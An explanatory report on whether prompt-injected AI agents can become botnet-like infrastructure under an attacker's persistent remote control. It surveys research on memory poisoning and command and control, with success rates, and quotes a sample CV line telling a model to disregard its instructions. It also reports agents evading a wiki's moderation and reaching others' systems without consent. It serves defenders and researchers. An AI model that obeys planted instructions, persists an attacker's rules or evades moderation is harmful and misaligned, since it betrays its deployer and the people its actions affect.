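# Hijacked AI agents as persistent, remotely controlled infrastructure

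## Botnets, AI agents and prompt injection

A botnet is a group of internet-connected devices that one party, the controller, has compromised and controls remotely. Each device is called a bot. Criminals have run botnets since around the turn of the century, first on home computers and later also on routers, cameras and television boxes. The researchers, companies and police forces that fight botnets have had about two decades to learn how they behave.

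An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, run commands or send messages as well as answer questions. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it for their own purposes. An attacker can sometimes make someone else's agent follow the attacker's instructions by getting it to read certain text, and researchers have shown that some agents then continue to accept new instructions from the attacker. An agent in that state is much like a bot, though it is less clear how far the likeness goes.

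### One infected machine

In late October 2026, Google and several partner companies dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) traces it to the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong. Google says Videostrong deliberately built a backdoor (hidden software that gives an outsider access) into its products to make money, so the boxes were compromised before anyone bought them. The malicious code loaded only after the owner first switched the box on, which allowed it to get past Google's certification tests.

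Most bots begin as clean machines and are later infected. The Mirai botnet, which became notorious in 2016, spread by itself from device to device by trying 64 well-known combinations of factory-set login and password. This crude method was enough to infect 65,000 routers, cameras and similar devices in a day and more than 600,000 at the peak, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Ordinary computers more often become infected when a user falls for a trick or an attacker exploits a software flaw.

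An infected machine has to contact its controller, a step called the check-in. Cloudflare's *What is the Mirai Botnet?* describes the usual arrangement, in which the bot sends timed signals to a server that the controller runs, and the connection stays open until the controller has a task for the bot. The channel that carries orders out and results back is called command and control (C2). The television boxes followed the same pattern. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that each box first downloaded its configuration and then held a connection open to receive orders.

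The operators could silently install apps, run commands, capture the screen and inject keystrokes, and Google saw them take live screenshots. But *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that most of the command traffic concerned installing, removing and configuring add-on modules. Videostrong sold access to criminal affiliates and loaded their software onto the boxes, with as many as three separate programs for relaying strangers' internet traffic on a single device. An infected box could keep working normally, so its owner might notice nothing.

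The backdoor was hard to remove. If an owner deleted it, it came back at the next restart, and even a factory reset might not clear it. Google took legal action against the domain names the boxes used to find their controllers' servers, which stopped the boxes from receiving commands but left the backdoor in place. By 8 November, Google had published no removal steps for boxes already sold. Authorities do sometimes remove malware from infected machines themselves. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*, reports that US federal authorities removed a malicious program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized domain names.

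Mirai, by contrast, stayed only in a device's working memory and had no way to persist, according to Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017), who studied its source code. Restarting the device removed it, but a device that kept its factory password could be infected again.

A typical bot goes through infection, check-in, orders, use and cleanup, but not every bot follows this pattern. *All Infections are Not Created Equal* (2021), a paper on predicting attacks from infected machines, notes that earlier studies had assumed a fixed sequence (trick or exploit, download, contact with the controller, attack). In the recorded traffic in its own experiments, the order of the stages varied significantly.

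### What botnets are for

The best-known use of botnets is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of bots send traffic to one website or network until it can no longer serve anyone else. In 2016 Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, and the hosting company OVH reported an attack of about one terabit per second, then the largest on public record. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes four botnets that investigators disrupted in March 2026. Together, the botnets had infected more than three million devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some reaching about 30 terabits per second.

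Customers pay for many of these attacks. The operators of the four botnets sold access to other criminals, and some attackers demanded money from victims to stop. The creator of one Mirai variant admitted in court that an internet provider in Liberia had paid $10,000 for attacks on its competitors.

Hiding traffic has also become a large business. A residential proxy routes a paying customer's traffic through a household's internet connection, so websites record the household's address instead of the customer's. Banks and retailers often check whether a visitor's address looks trustworthy and comes from the right place, and a real home connection can pass both checks. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) lists account takeovers, advertising fraud and the mass copying of web pages for AI projects among the uses of residential proxies.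 The XCPE botnet supplied several of these proxy services. Another botnet, Popa, had turned at least two million devices into always-on proxies, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

Advertising fraud, in which bots generate views or clicks that advertisers pay for, can fund a botnet by itself. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put that network at over 10 million devices, all with malware installed before sale. Other controllers exploit the data and hardware of the infected machines. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* describes a botnet of Windows computers that stole passwords and cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in to a website) and mined cryptocurrency on its victims' hardware.

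For most of these purposes, one device is about as good as another, because the controller wants only its internet connection, IP address and processor. XCPE, for example, infected some karaoke machines. For theft, however, a machine's value depends on who owns it and what it can access.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text should come next. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software around it combines the deployer's standing instructions, the latest request and any relevant documents into one long text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply calls for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

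An agent has several other parts around that loop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning. Memory consists of notes the agent keeps between sessions. An agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to its deployer's email, files or payment systems. Many agents have scheduled tasks that run when nobody is using the agent.

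Where these parts run or are stored depends on the product. People run OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, on their own computers and talk to it through ordinary chat apps. A freeCodeCamp tutorial, *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, has the deployer supply a machine that stays on, a messaging account and a key to the service of a model provider, the company whose servers run the language model. *Architecture Overview*, part of an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, describes the memory, configuration and credentials as files on the deployer's disk, with only the model elsewhere. The model can also run locally if the deployer has the hardware for it.

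However, the files do not necessarily stay private. *Core Concepts*, from the same guide, points out that text from memory goes into the prompts, so the model provider receives it too. The provider's servers interpret the prompts, while the deployer's machine stores the files and carries out the actions. OpenClaw's introduction warns that tools run directly on the deployer's computer unless the deployer sets up a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access.

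OpenClaw also has what its documentation calls a heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the software starts a turn in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention, so the agent reads and acts all day without anyone prompting it.

Other agents run mostly or entirely on the vendor's servers, and the deployer has little more than an account. An attacker then has no home computer to infect, but the agent may still have access to the deployer's mailbox and calendar.

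How much harm a compromised agent can do depends largely on that access. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access and can alter contracts and approve payments, which is more than a botnet's controller could do with a hijacked television box. The example shows why the agencies advise never giving an agent unrestricted access and, for now, using agents only for low-risk tasks.

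### Prompt injection and other ways in

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the software developer Simon Willison with coining the term in September 2022. It traces how such attacks developed into "promptware", the paper's word for prompts engineered to behave like malware.

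David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's system asks a language model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out an indirect prompt injection, without direct access to the recruiter's system, by writing text that the system later read. If the candidate had typed the same line into a chat window offered by the firm, the injection would have been direct.

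The user carries out a direct prompt injection but is the victim of an indirect one, which is the kind relevant to botnets. Brodt and colleagues observe that one poisoned web page or document can affect every user whose application retrieves it, with no further work by the attacker. Images and sound recordings can also carry injected instructions.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types SQL into a field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this by passing the query and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command.

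Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The deployer's instructions and the candidate's CV both reach the model as ordinary text, and IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the model can tell them apart only by relying on its training and their wording. David C goes further and argues that there is no distinction to enforce inside the model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give priority to its deployer's instructions, marking outside content as data, or scanning that content for suspicious phrases. David C thinks these measures may never remove the risk, and that it is safer to assume the model can be fooled and to limit what it can do when that happens.

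That is a judgment about how these models work, not a proof, and the attacks do not always succeed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may not act on text that an attacker gets into its prompt. The same attack may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted malicious material where coding tools and personal assistants, including OpenClaw, were likely to come across it while looking for something else. In small trials of 10 or 20 runs each, the agents fetched the material and acted on it in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the product and the model.

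Attackers have other ways into an agent:

- A deployer may leave the agent's control interface open to the internet, where strangers can reach it.
- The software around the model can have ordinary programming flaws, which an attacker exploits without involving the model at all.
- Add-ons can be malicious from the start, and attackers publish some of them under names that resemble those of legitimate tools.
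- An attacker who steals an agent's keys can impersonate it.

### From bots to agents

Much of what defenders know about botnets depends on bots being simple and alike. Every copy of the original Mirai ran the same program, with ten built-in attack methods, and its controller could count on each bot to carry out an order the same way. A hijacked agent, however, passes its orders through a language model, which may refuse or misread them. The agent may also carry out orders that no programmer planned for, using accounts that its deployer opened for it.

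The usual signs of infection are also less reliable for agents. A television box that keeps a connection open to an unknown server is suspicious, but an agent normally contacts its model provider all day. An attacker may leave no malicious program on the machine, only a few sentences in the agent's memory. Seizing a domain name cuts off bots that look for their controller there, but it may not cut off a hijacked agent, which can take instructions from almost anything it reads.

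Two decades of botnet research are still useful here, because controllers still need a way to reach the systems they have compromised and a reason to make the effort. Spira and colleagues already write of "agentic botnets", but in the attack they consider, the agent is mainly a way in, and it installs an ordinary bot on its deployer's computer. The harder case is an agent that is itself the bot, which raises the question of which findings about botnets still apply when the compromised system reads and interprets language.

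## What counts as a hijacked agent under remote control

Researchers and journalists use words such as "hijacked", "zombie" and "botnet" for several different situations involving AI agents. Sometimes an attacker controls a victim's agent. In other cases the attacker controls only a computer or a stolen account, and in some there is no attacker at all. Three conditions pick out the situation that most resembles a botnet:

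- The agent belongs to someone else and still runs for that deployer.
- The attacker's influence over the agent outlasts the session in which it began.
- The attacker can send the agent new orders.

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while still running for its deployer. It is under remote control only if the attacker also has both persistence and command and control.

Who owns the agent affects what the attacker gains and how hard the cleanup is. Hijacking a victim's agent gives the attacker access to the victim's accounts and data, and the victim pays for the model. Cleanup is also harder, because the deployer still needs the agent to do its job. If the attacker owns the agent, nobody else depends on it, so the model provider can close the account behind it.

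A session is one continuous conversation or task. When it ends, the software discards the prompt it has built up, and the attacker's text is lost unless a copy remains somewhere the agent will read again. Brodt and colleagues point out that without persistence, an attacker has to inject the instructions again for every interaction, which limits the scale and impact of an attack.

By this standard Mirai was barely persistent, because it did not survive a restart. But the routers and cameras it infected can run for months between restarts, whereas many agent sessions last only minutes. The distinction is less clear for always-on assistants, because an agent that stayed in one session for weeks could serve an attacker all that time without meeting the persistence condition.

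An attacker can also plant a fixed instruction, such as one to recommend a certain product, and never contact the agent again. This may do lasting harm, but the attacker cannot change the instruction later. *AgentWorm* (2026), a research demonstration of attacks that spread from agent to agent, separates the orders from the infection, so the attacker can change what an agent does without infecting it again. The agent counts as the bot only if it receives the orders itself; if another program on the same computer receives them, that program is the bot.

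### Cases outside the definition

Most prompt injections end with the session. The job candidate who hid a line in a CV could influence one scoring decision, but the recruiter's system would start on the next CV with a clean prompt. A single injection can still be serious if it makes an agent send out a confidential file or transfer money, but the attacker no longer controls the agent afterwards. *Zombie Agents* (2026), a study of persistent attacks, uses these simpler injections as its baseline.

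An agent can also let an attacker into the computer it runs on. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an October 2024 demonstration of an attack on an Anthropic tool that lets Claude models operate a computer. Rehberger asked the agent to visit a web page, and instructions on the page led it to download and run a program. Within seconds, he had remote control of the machine. He called the result an "AI Zombie".

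The program was conventional control software, however, and any further orders would go to it without passing through Claude. If the owner had then deleted the agent, Rehberger would still have controlled the computer. Brodt and colleagues likewise say that the language model provided only initial access, both in this case and in a similar one from August 2025 involving Devin, a coding agent. The "agentic botnets" of Spira and colleagues are also of this kind.

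This route appeals to attackers because an ordinary bot carries out orders more predictably than a language model does. Brodt and colleagues found that most attacks that ran code on a machine then used conventional control software. Defenders can find and remove such software with methods they already have. Controlling the agent itself makes more sense when the agent cannot run outside programs, or when the attacker mainly wants the accounts it can use.

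Attackers also build their own agents instead of hijacking other people's. In August 2026, Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* described a botnet of Linux machines whose controller uses a language model. Every machine runs the same malicious program, but its AI component is active only on the controller. That component sends the model information about the botnet and turns some of the replies into proposed actions. A human operator must approve these actions before they run, except for some minor housekeeping. The ordinary bots scan for victims, spread the infection and attack networks without using the model.

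Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data. The operator could keep the agents running and give them new instructions, but any deployer can do that with their own agents.

Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure but refused requests to find or exploit weaknesses. The operator then turned to locally run models altered to remove their refusals, but these were less effective. The agents made frequent mistakes and passed over a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

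A controller of hijacked agents might have even more trouble, because the victims choose which models their agents use. But Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker may not need to overcome a model's refusals if the injected instructions are for something the model would normally do. Forwarding an email is routine for many agents, unlike breaking into a server.

Attackers are using their own AI more often. *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (November 2026) reports that Symantec's researchers had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a move from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. Fadilpašić's *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (July 2026) describes a hacker who used a Google AI tool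 to run a small botnet. These cases show what attackers can do with agents, but they are not evidence that attackers control agents belonging to other people.

### Stolen models and agents without a controller

An attacker can use a victim's model without taking over an agent, which is usually called LLMjacking. The attacker steals a key to a paid service or finds a privately run model left open to the internet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received six-figure cloud bills and that criminals trade stolen credentials in underground markets. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware.

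Some attackers use these models to run agents. In March 2026, Zenity Labs saw someone connect a kit of 150 attack tools to an exposed model, and Sysdig saw a similar arrangement in June. The attacker supplies the instructions and tools but uses the model owner's computing power.

Symantec reported a more elaborate example on 21 October 2026. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy for attackers, that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), they captured the full instructions of an attacker's agent that looks for exposed models and uses them to plan its attacks. The agent was instructed to find targets, break in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The honeypot ran none of the attacker's tools, so Symantec learned how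 the agent was designed but not how well it worked.

The agent described in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was mainly seeking models to do its planning, and it then used its own tools to attack separate victims. Fadilpašić presents this as an agent recruiting other agents, but an exposed model by itself has no mailbox, memory or daily tasks for an attacker to take over. If the owner closes off access, the attacker's agent has to find another model.

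Some of the targets come closer to being agents. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the systems attackers were looking for included servers that connect a model to tools. An attacker who reached one of these servers might be able to use the owner's tools as well as the owner's computing power.

Agents can also misbehave with no outside controller. Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months while evading its moderation. In this case the agents did the hijacking, and Townsend compares their tactics to those in an earlier breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted in July and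 August 2026 that their models had reached other organisations' systems without consent. Such incidents can do real damage, but defenders have no controller to trace or command channel to cut, so the company running the agents has to stop them.

None of the four cases that the table compares meets all three conditions.

| Case | Someone else's agent? | Does the influence outlast the session? | Can the attacker send new orders? |
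|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer-use tool | Yes | Only through the installed program | Only to the installed program |
| ToxNetV2 | No, the bots are ordinary machines and the AI is the attacker's | Not in a victim's agent | Yes, but to ordinary bots |
| BOSSAI | No, the agents are the attacker's | Yes | Yes |
| The agent in Symantec's report | No, only the model is someone else's | Not shown | Yes, while the model stays exposed |

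### Promptware and its seven stages

Brodt and colleagues provide the broadest survey of attacks that might meet the definition. Promptware, their term for prompts that work like malware, does not include ordinary software exploits, even against AI products, if no prompt sets them off. They divide a promptware attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets instructions into the model's prompt through prompt injection.
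2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get the model to do things it would normally refuse, which is also known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt uses the model to find out what data and tools the application offers.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker can change the instructions from a distance.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
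7. Actions on objective: the attacker achieves the final aim, such as stealing data or money.

An attack can skip or combine stages. For example, an attacker can steal data without gaining persistence. But command and control requires persistence in this scheme, and the application must also fetch internet content that the attacker can influence.

The survey covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Its main table marks 17 of them as persistent. In nine, the instructions wait in material such as emails or documents and take effect only when the application retrieves them. Six use a stronger form, such as planting the instructions in the application's long-term memory, and another stores them in a code repository. The remaining attack, called Reprompt, lasts only for the current session and so does not meet the authors' own definition of persistence. That leaves 16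 whose influence outlasts a session. (One passage in the paper counts six persistent attacks in 2024, but another passage and the table both give five.)

Only two of the 36 entries have command and control through prompts. One is Reprompt, in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server during a session. The other is an October 2024 demonstration in which instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching new ones. Only the ChatGPT demonstration meets all three conditions.

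The paper gives conflicting totals for attacks that went through four or more stages, with at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. The table lists 22, of which seven date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 and January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches the later period alone. No attack went through more than five stages.

Persistence became more common. None of the three attacks from 2023 had it, compared with five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 after that, including Reprompt. But the sample is a selection of prominent cases, many of them the work of researchers looking for new weaknesses. The increase may partly reflect what researchers decided to try, and it is weak evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

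Eleven of the attacks in the table could spread beyond where they began, but neither of the two with command and control could. A botnet's controller would want both abilities. *AgentWorm* combined them in March 2026, after the survey ended, though again only as a research demonstration.

### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers place prompt injections on live web pages. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published examples from its own monitoring. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* identifies 22 techniques for building and hiding the injected instructions. The attackers' aims included destroying data, making unauthorised payments and promoting a phishing site. The paper's summary does not list lasting control of an agent among the aims.

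One page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. It contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing the ad to approve it. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real example of its kind but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working ad checker. It concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection. The evidence of attempts is strong, but Unit 42 has little information about which ones succeed, so it ranks attacks by the attacker's intent.

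Google and the security company Forcepoint have also found similar material. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes their reports, which appeared in the same week. Google searched a collection of two to three billion web pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. A search like this can find instructions left for agents, but it cannot show whether an agent obeyed them.

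In their survey, Brodt and colleagues describe a November 2024 incident in which someone sent messages directly to Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, and persuaded it to hand over $47,000. They call this the first real financial impact of promptware, but they record neither persistence nor command and control.

Attempts to gain persistence have also occurred outside research, though the known examples come from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had tried to plant instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* says Microsoft found more than 50 examples in 60 days, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Automation Switch quotes Microsoft as calling them attempts to influence memory for promotion, so the count does not show how many worked. A successful attempt would leave a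 fixed preference in someone else's assistant after the session ended, but the company would have no way to send the assistant new orders.

In October 2026, the security company Sekoia described an attack that comes closer to remote control. Sekoia ran a decoy server with Flowise, a platform that connects language models to databases, credentials and other tools. An attacker stole credentials from the server and tried to turn its AI agent into an interactive assistant for planning attacks. The attacker was giving instructions to an agent that appeared to belong to someone else, and could have continued for as long as the access lasted. However, access to a server is not the same as a foothold in the agent, and this agent was part of the decoy.

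Real attackers have tried to inject instructions, plant instructions that persist, and use other people's agents interactively. The clear examples that meet all three conditions come from demonstrations. The lack of clear criminal cases is only weak evidence that there have been none, because investigators can find a malicious web page more easily than a few altered sentences in a private agent's memory.

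## How attacker instructions survive in an agent

Persistence, the survival of an attacker's foothold after the session or process in which it began, can take more than one form. An attack on an agent can leave behind an instruction, access or a compromised host:

- An instruction is text that the agent will read again, such as a false note in its memory. It has no effect until the software puts it into a prompt and the model acts on it.
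- Access means passwords, keys or accounts that the attacker can use directly. A stolen key to a mailbox works from any computer, even if the deployer has switched the agent off.
- A compromised host is a computer that runs the attacker's own program, as in the demonstrations with Claude's computer-use tool and Devin.

One attack can plant an instruction, such as a false note, steal a key and install a program. Defenders must delete the instruction, replace the key and remove the program separately. Only the instruction keeps the agent itself working for the attacker, so most research on persistence in agents is about text.

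### Two ways back into the prompt

Brodt and colleagues classify persistent attacks by how the stored text gets back into the prompt.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the attacker's instruction sits in material that the agent may consult, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. The agent's software searches this material and adds the passages that seem most relevant to the current task to the prompt. A poisoned document about invoices may therefore take effect when the user asks about a payment but not when the user asks about flights.

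In retrieval-independent persistence, the instruction sits in memory that the software loads every time, whatever the task. Brodt and colleagues give the saved memories of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples. They describe the instruction's return as guaranteed, whereas the return of a retrieval-dependent instruction is only probable. The model may still not follow the instruction after reading it.

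In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in 486 test cases with five models, using an agent similar to OpenClaw. They gave the agent a malicious request, ended the session, discarded the conversation and then made a harmless request in a new session. Planted text always reappeared in the new session if the agent had saved it somewhere that the software loads by default, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for it. In most of the cases where the text did not reappear, the agent had not run a search.

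The attack has to clear two other hurdles as well. The agent must save the text in the first place, and the model must act on it later. The overall success rate is the product of the three:

success = share saved × share of those that return × share of those acted on

In shopping tasks, the model GLM-5.1 saved the planted text in only 37% of attempts. But the text returned in 93% of those cases, and the model then always acted on it, so about 35% of the attacks succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B saved the text in 96% of attempts but acted on it in only 40% of the cases where it returned, so 28% of the attacks succeeded. The average success rate across all models and tasks was 41.9%.

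Many agents search their memory the way they search documents, so a planted memory doesn't always load automatically. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a separate model picks out the memories that seem relevant. The system retrieved planted memories for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related subject, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Bots controlled through such memories would respond to their controller mainly when their owners raised a related subject.

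### Where instructions can stay

Attacker instructions can persist in an agent's memory, the best-studied location, and researchers have planted lasting instructions there in ChatGPT and the coding assistant Windsurf. Instructions can also persist in stored messages and files. The survey by Brodt and colleagues includes Morris II, a March 2024 demonstration in which the malicious text stayed in the email databases that AI assistants search, and AgentHopper, from December 2025, which used code repositories both to persist and to spread.

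Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, identifies the software around the model as another place where attacker instructions can survive. Agents routinely read startup instructions, tool descriptions and other configuration text, and add-ons can bring in more instructions. Matsuoka concludes that experiments have already produced hidden instructions in this software, as well as in memory and searchable documents. Scheduled tasks may also carry hidden instructions, because the software stores their text to run it again.

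A model can also have a backdoor in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This differs from a hijacked agent because whoever supplied or altered the model put the backdoor there. The attacks on memory and documents work with an unaltered model.

### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, Johann Rehberger's "SpAIware" attack showed that a web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. If a user had ChatGPT browse the page, the instruction became part of every later conversation, and ChatGPT kept leaking the user's data.

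OpenAI fixed the leak in its iOS and macOS apps that month. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, Rehberger's own account, explains that these apps had lacked a safeguard that limits which web addresses ChatGPT may open. The fix blocked that route for sending data out, but outside content could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger used this remaining weakness in the October 2024 demonstration, in which ChatGPT kept fetching new orders. He also found permitted addresses through which data could leak again. His recommendations to OpenAI included having ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory.

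A year later, the security company Radware described another attack in *ZombieAgent* (unrelated to the study *Zombie Agents*), in which a user has to share a malicious file with ChatGPT only once. ChatGPT saved the file's instructions to memory and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in a new chat. In the demonstration, the task was to leak data. The researchers also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice.

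OpenAI had tried to prevent such attacks by restricting how ChatGPT could combine its memory with connected services such as Gmail, but the restrictions left a gap. The planted memory led ChatGPT to read an email from the attacker, so the attack persisted in both the memory and the mailbox. The user would have had to remove both, because deleting the email would have left the rule in memory, and ChatGPT might have read the email again if only the memory had been cleared.

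Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December. Radware (2026) announced the discovery publicly on 8 January 2026. Such a fix protects users from new infections but does not necessarily delete memories an attacker has already planted.

These fixes did not stop attackers from planting memories either. In spring 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT website. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 cases, and so did Claude. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, the result shows that planting was still possible, but not how often a typical attempt would work.

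### How long a planted memory keeps its effect

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned input through as many as 60 sessions. The agent did office work, travel planning, banking and workplace messaging, using one of five open-source memory systems. The attacker's aims included getting the agent to transfer $10 and to recommend a particular hotel. When every task in a sequence was of the same kind, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When the researchers used another model to tailor the poisoned text to each memory system, the range rose to 9% to 46%.

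In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks from the first ten sessions to beyond the thirtieth. Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the prompt, which fits the distinction between text that loads every time and text that has to be retrieved.

However, these agents started with empty memories. The researchers repeated the test with agents that had already stored about 50 harmless conversations, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The attacker then achieved their aim in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never in Letta. Yang and colleagues suggest that Letta's existing memories influenced what it moved into the permanent part of its memory, where an instruction has to be stored to load every time.

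A low success rate per task can still add up. In Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, the attacker succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of the sequences. One success may be enough for a thief, but someone who wants to send a bot orders every day would need it to obey more reliably.

The planted text also spread to new memory entries, because the record of a session in which an agent acted on it could go into memory too. In the tests with untailored text, 18% to 40% of the sessions in which poisoned text came back involved such copies or rewritten entries. A deployer who deletes the original entry may therefore miss others.

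In *Zombie Agents*, researchers at the National University of Singapore tested a simpler kind of memory that keeps recent text and drops the oldest. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once the memory filled up. But instructions that also made the agent keep returning to the attacker's web page remained after more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, because each visit put them back. The attack's success rate fell from about 77% to 15% or less when agents stored lessons from their experience instead of the raw history.

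The setup favoured the attacker because the researchers chose early tasks that led the agent to the malicious page. Agents with searchable memory went through 300 rounds of such tasks. The experiment shows what can happen after repeated exposure, but an agent in ordinary use may never come across the page.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates. The researchers exposed agents to a malicious rule, checked that it was in memory, deleted the source and then set a normal task in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, the agents followed the rule in 59% to 76% of cases. But these percentages count only cases in which the agent had saved the rule, and the later task always involved the decision the rule was meant to change. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention. MemoryDojo counts every later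 task, whether or not the planted text was relevant or even still in memory.

The two results are therefore compatible, because a planted instruction is powerful once it is in memory and a relevant task comes up, but each of these conditions often fails. Pulipaka and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined all the stages of their attack. When the goal was to make an agent take an action, the success rate across six models ranged from 3% to 66% on related tasks and never exceeded 5% on unrelated ones.

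Wang and colleagues also looked at whether a user would notice. In one example, an agent writes the expense summary that the user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient of the money. On average, in 56% of cases the agent followed the malicious rule and finished its task with no visible sign of trouble, which would give its owner little reason to reset it.

Automatic filters did not help much. Xie and colleagues tried four widely used filters for prompt injection, and the best caught 15% of the malicious requests on the way in and 36% of the planted texts when they came back. Warnings in the agent's standing instructions worked better for some models. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, optimised warnings reduced the share of false memories saved by the model Kimi-K2.6 from 95% to 6%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the warnings, the share rose to 65%. Claude Sonnet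 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none under the same warnings, even against the adapted attack.

All these studies measure persistence in sessions or tasks, not days. A memory that fades after 30 sessions would last about 15 hours in an agent that starts a new session every half hour, but about 15 weeks in an assistant that someone uses twice a week.

### Mirai and reinfection

Botnet research gives a reason not to judge persistence by one machine alone. Restarting a device removed Mirai. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017), which proposes a way to defeat the botnet, notes that the device should then stay clean for a while.

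The botnet lasted anyway, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) analysed seven months of its activity. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes how infected devices went on to infect others. A device that restarted with its old password therefore came back online while thousands of bots were looking for that weakness.

Mirai also stayed in use after its creators stopped running it. Three men pleaded guilty, but the source code had leaked and other criminals built dozens of variants. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites a Cloudflare report in which Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer denial-of-service attack in early 2025.

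The infection persisted across the population of devices even though it did not persist in any single one. Restarting a device removed the infection but not its cause. The 2017 proposal gives two lasting remedies: fixing the weak password or closing the device to remote logins.

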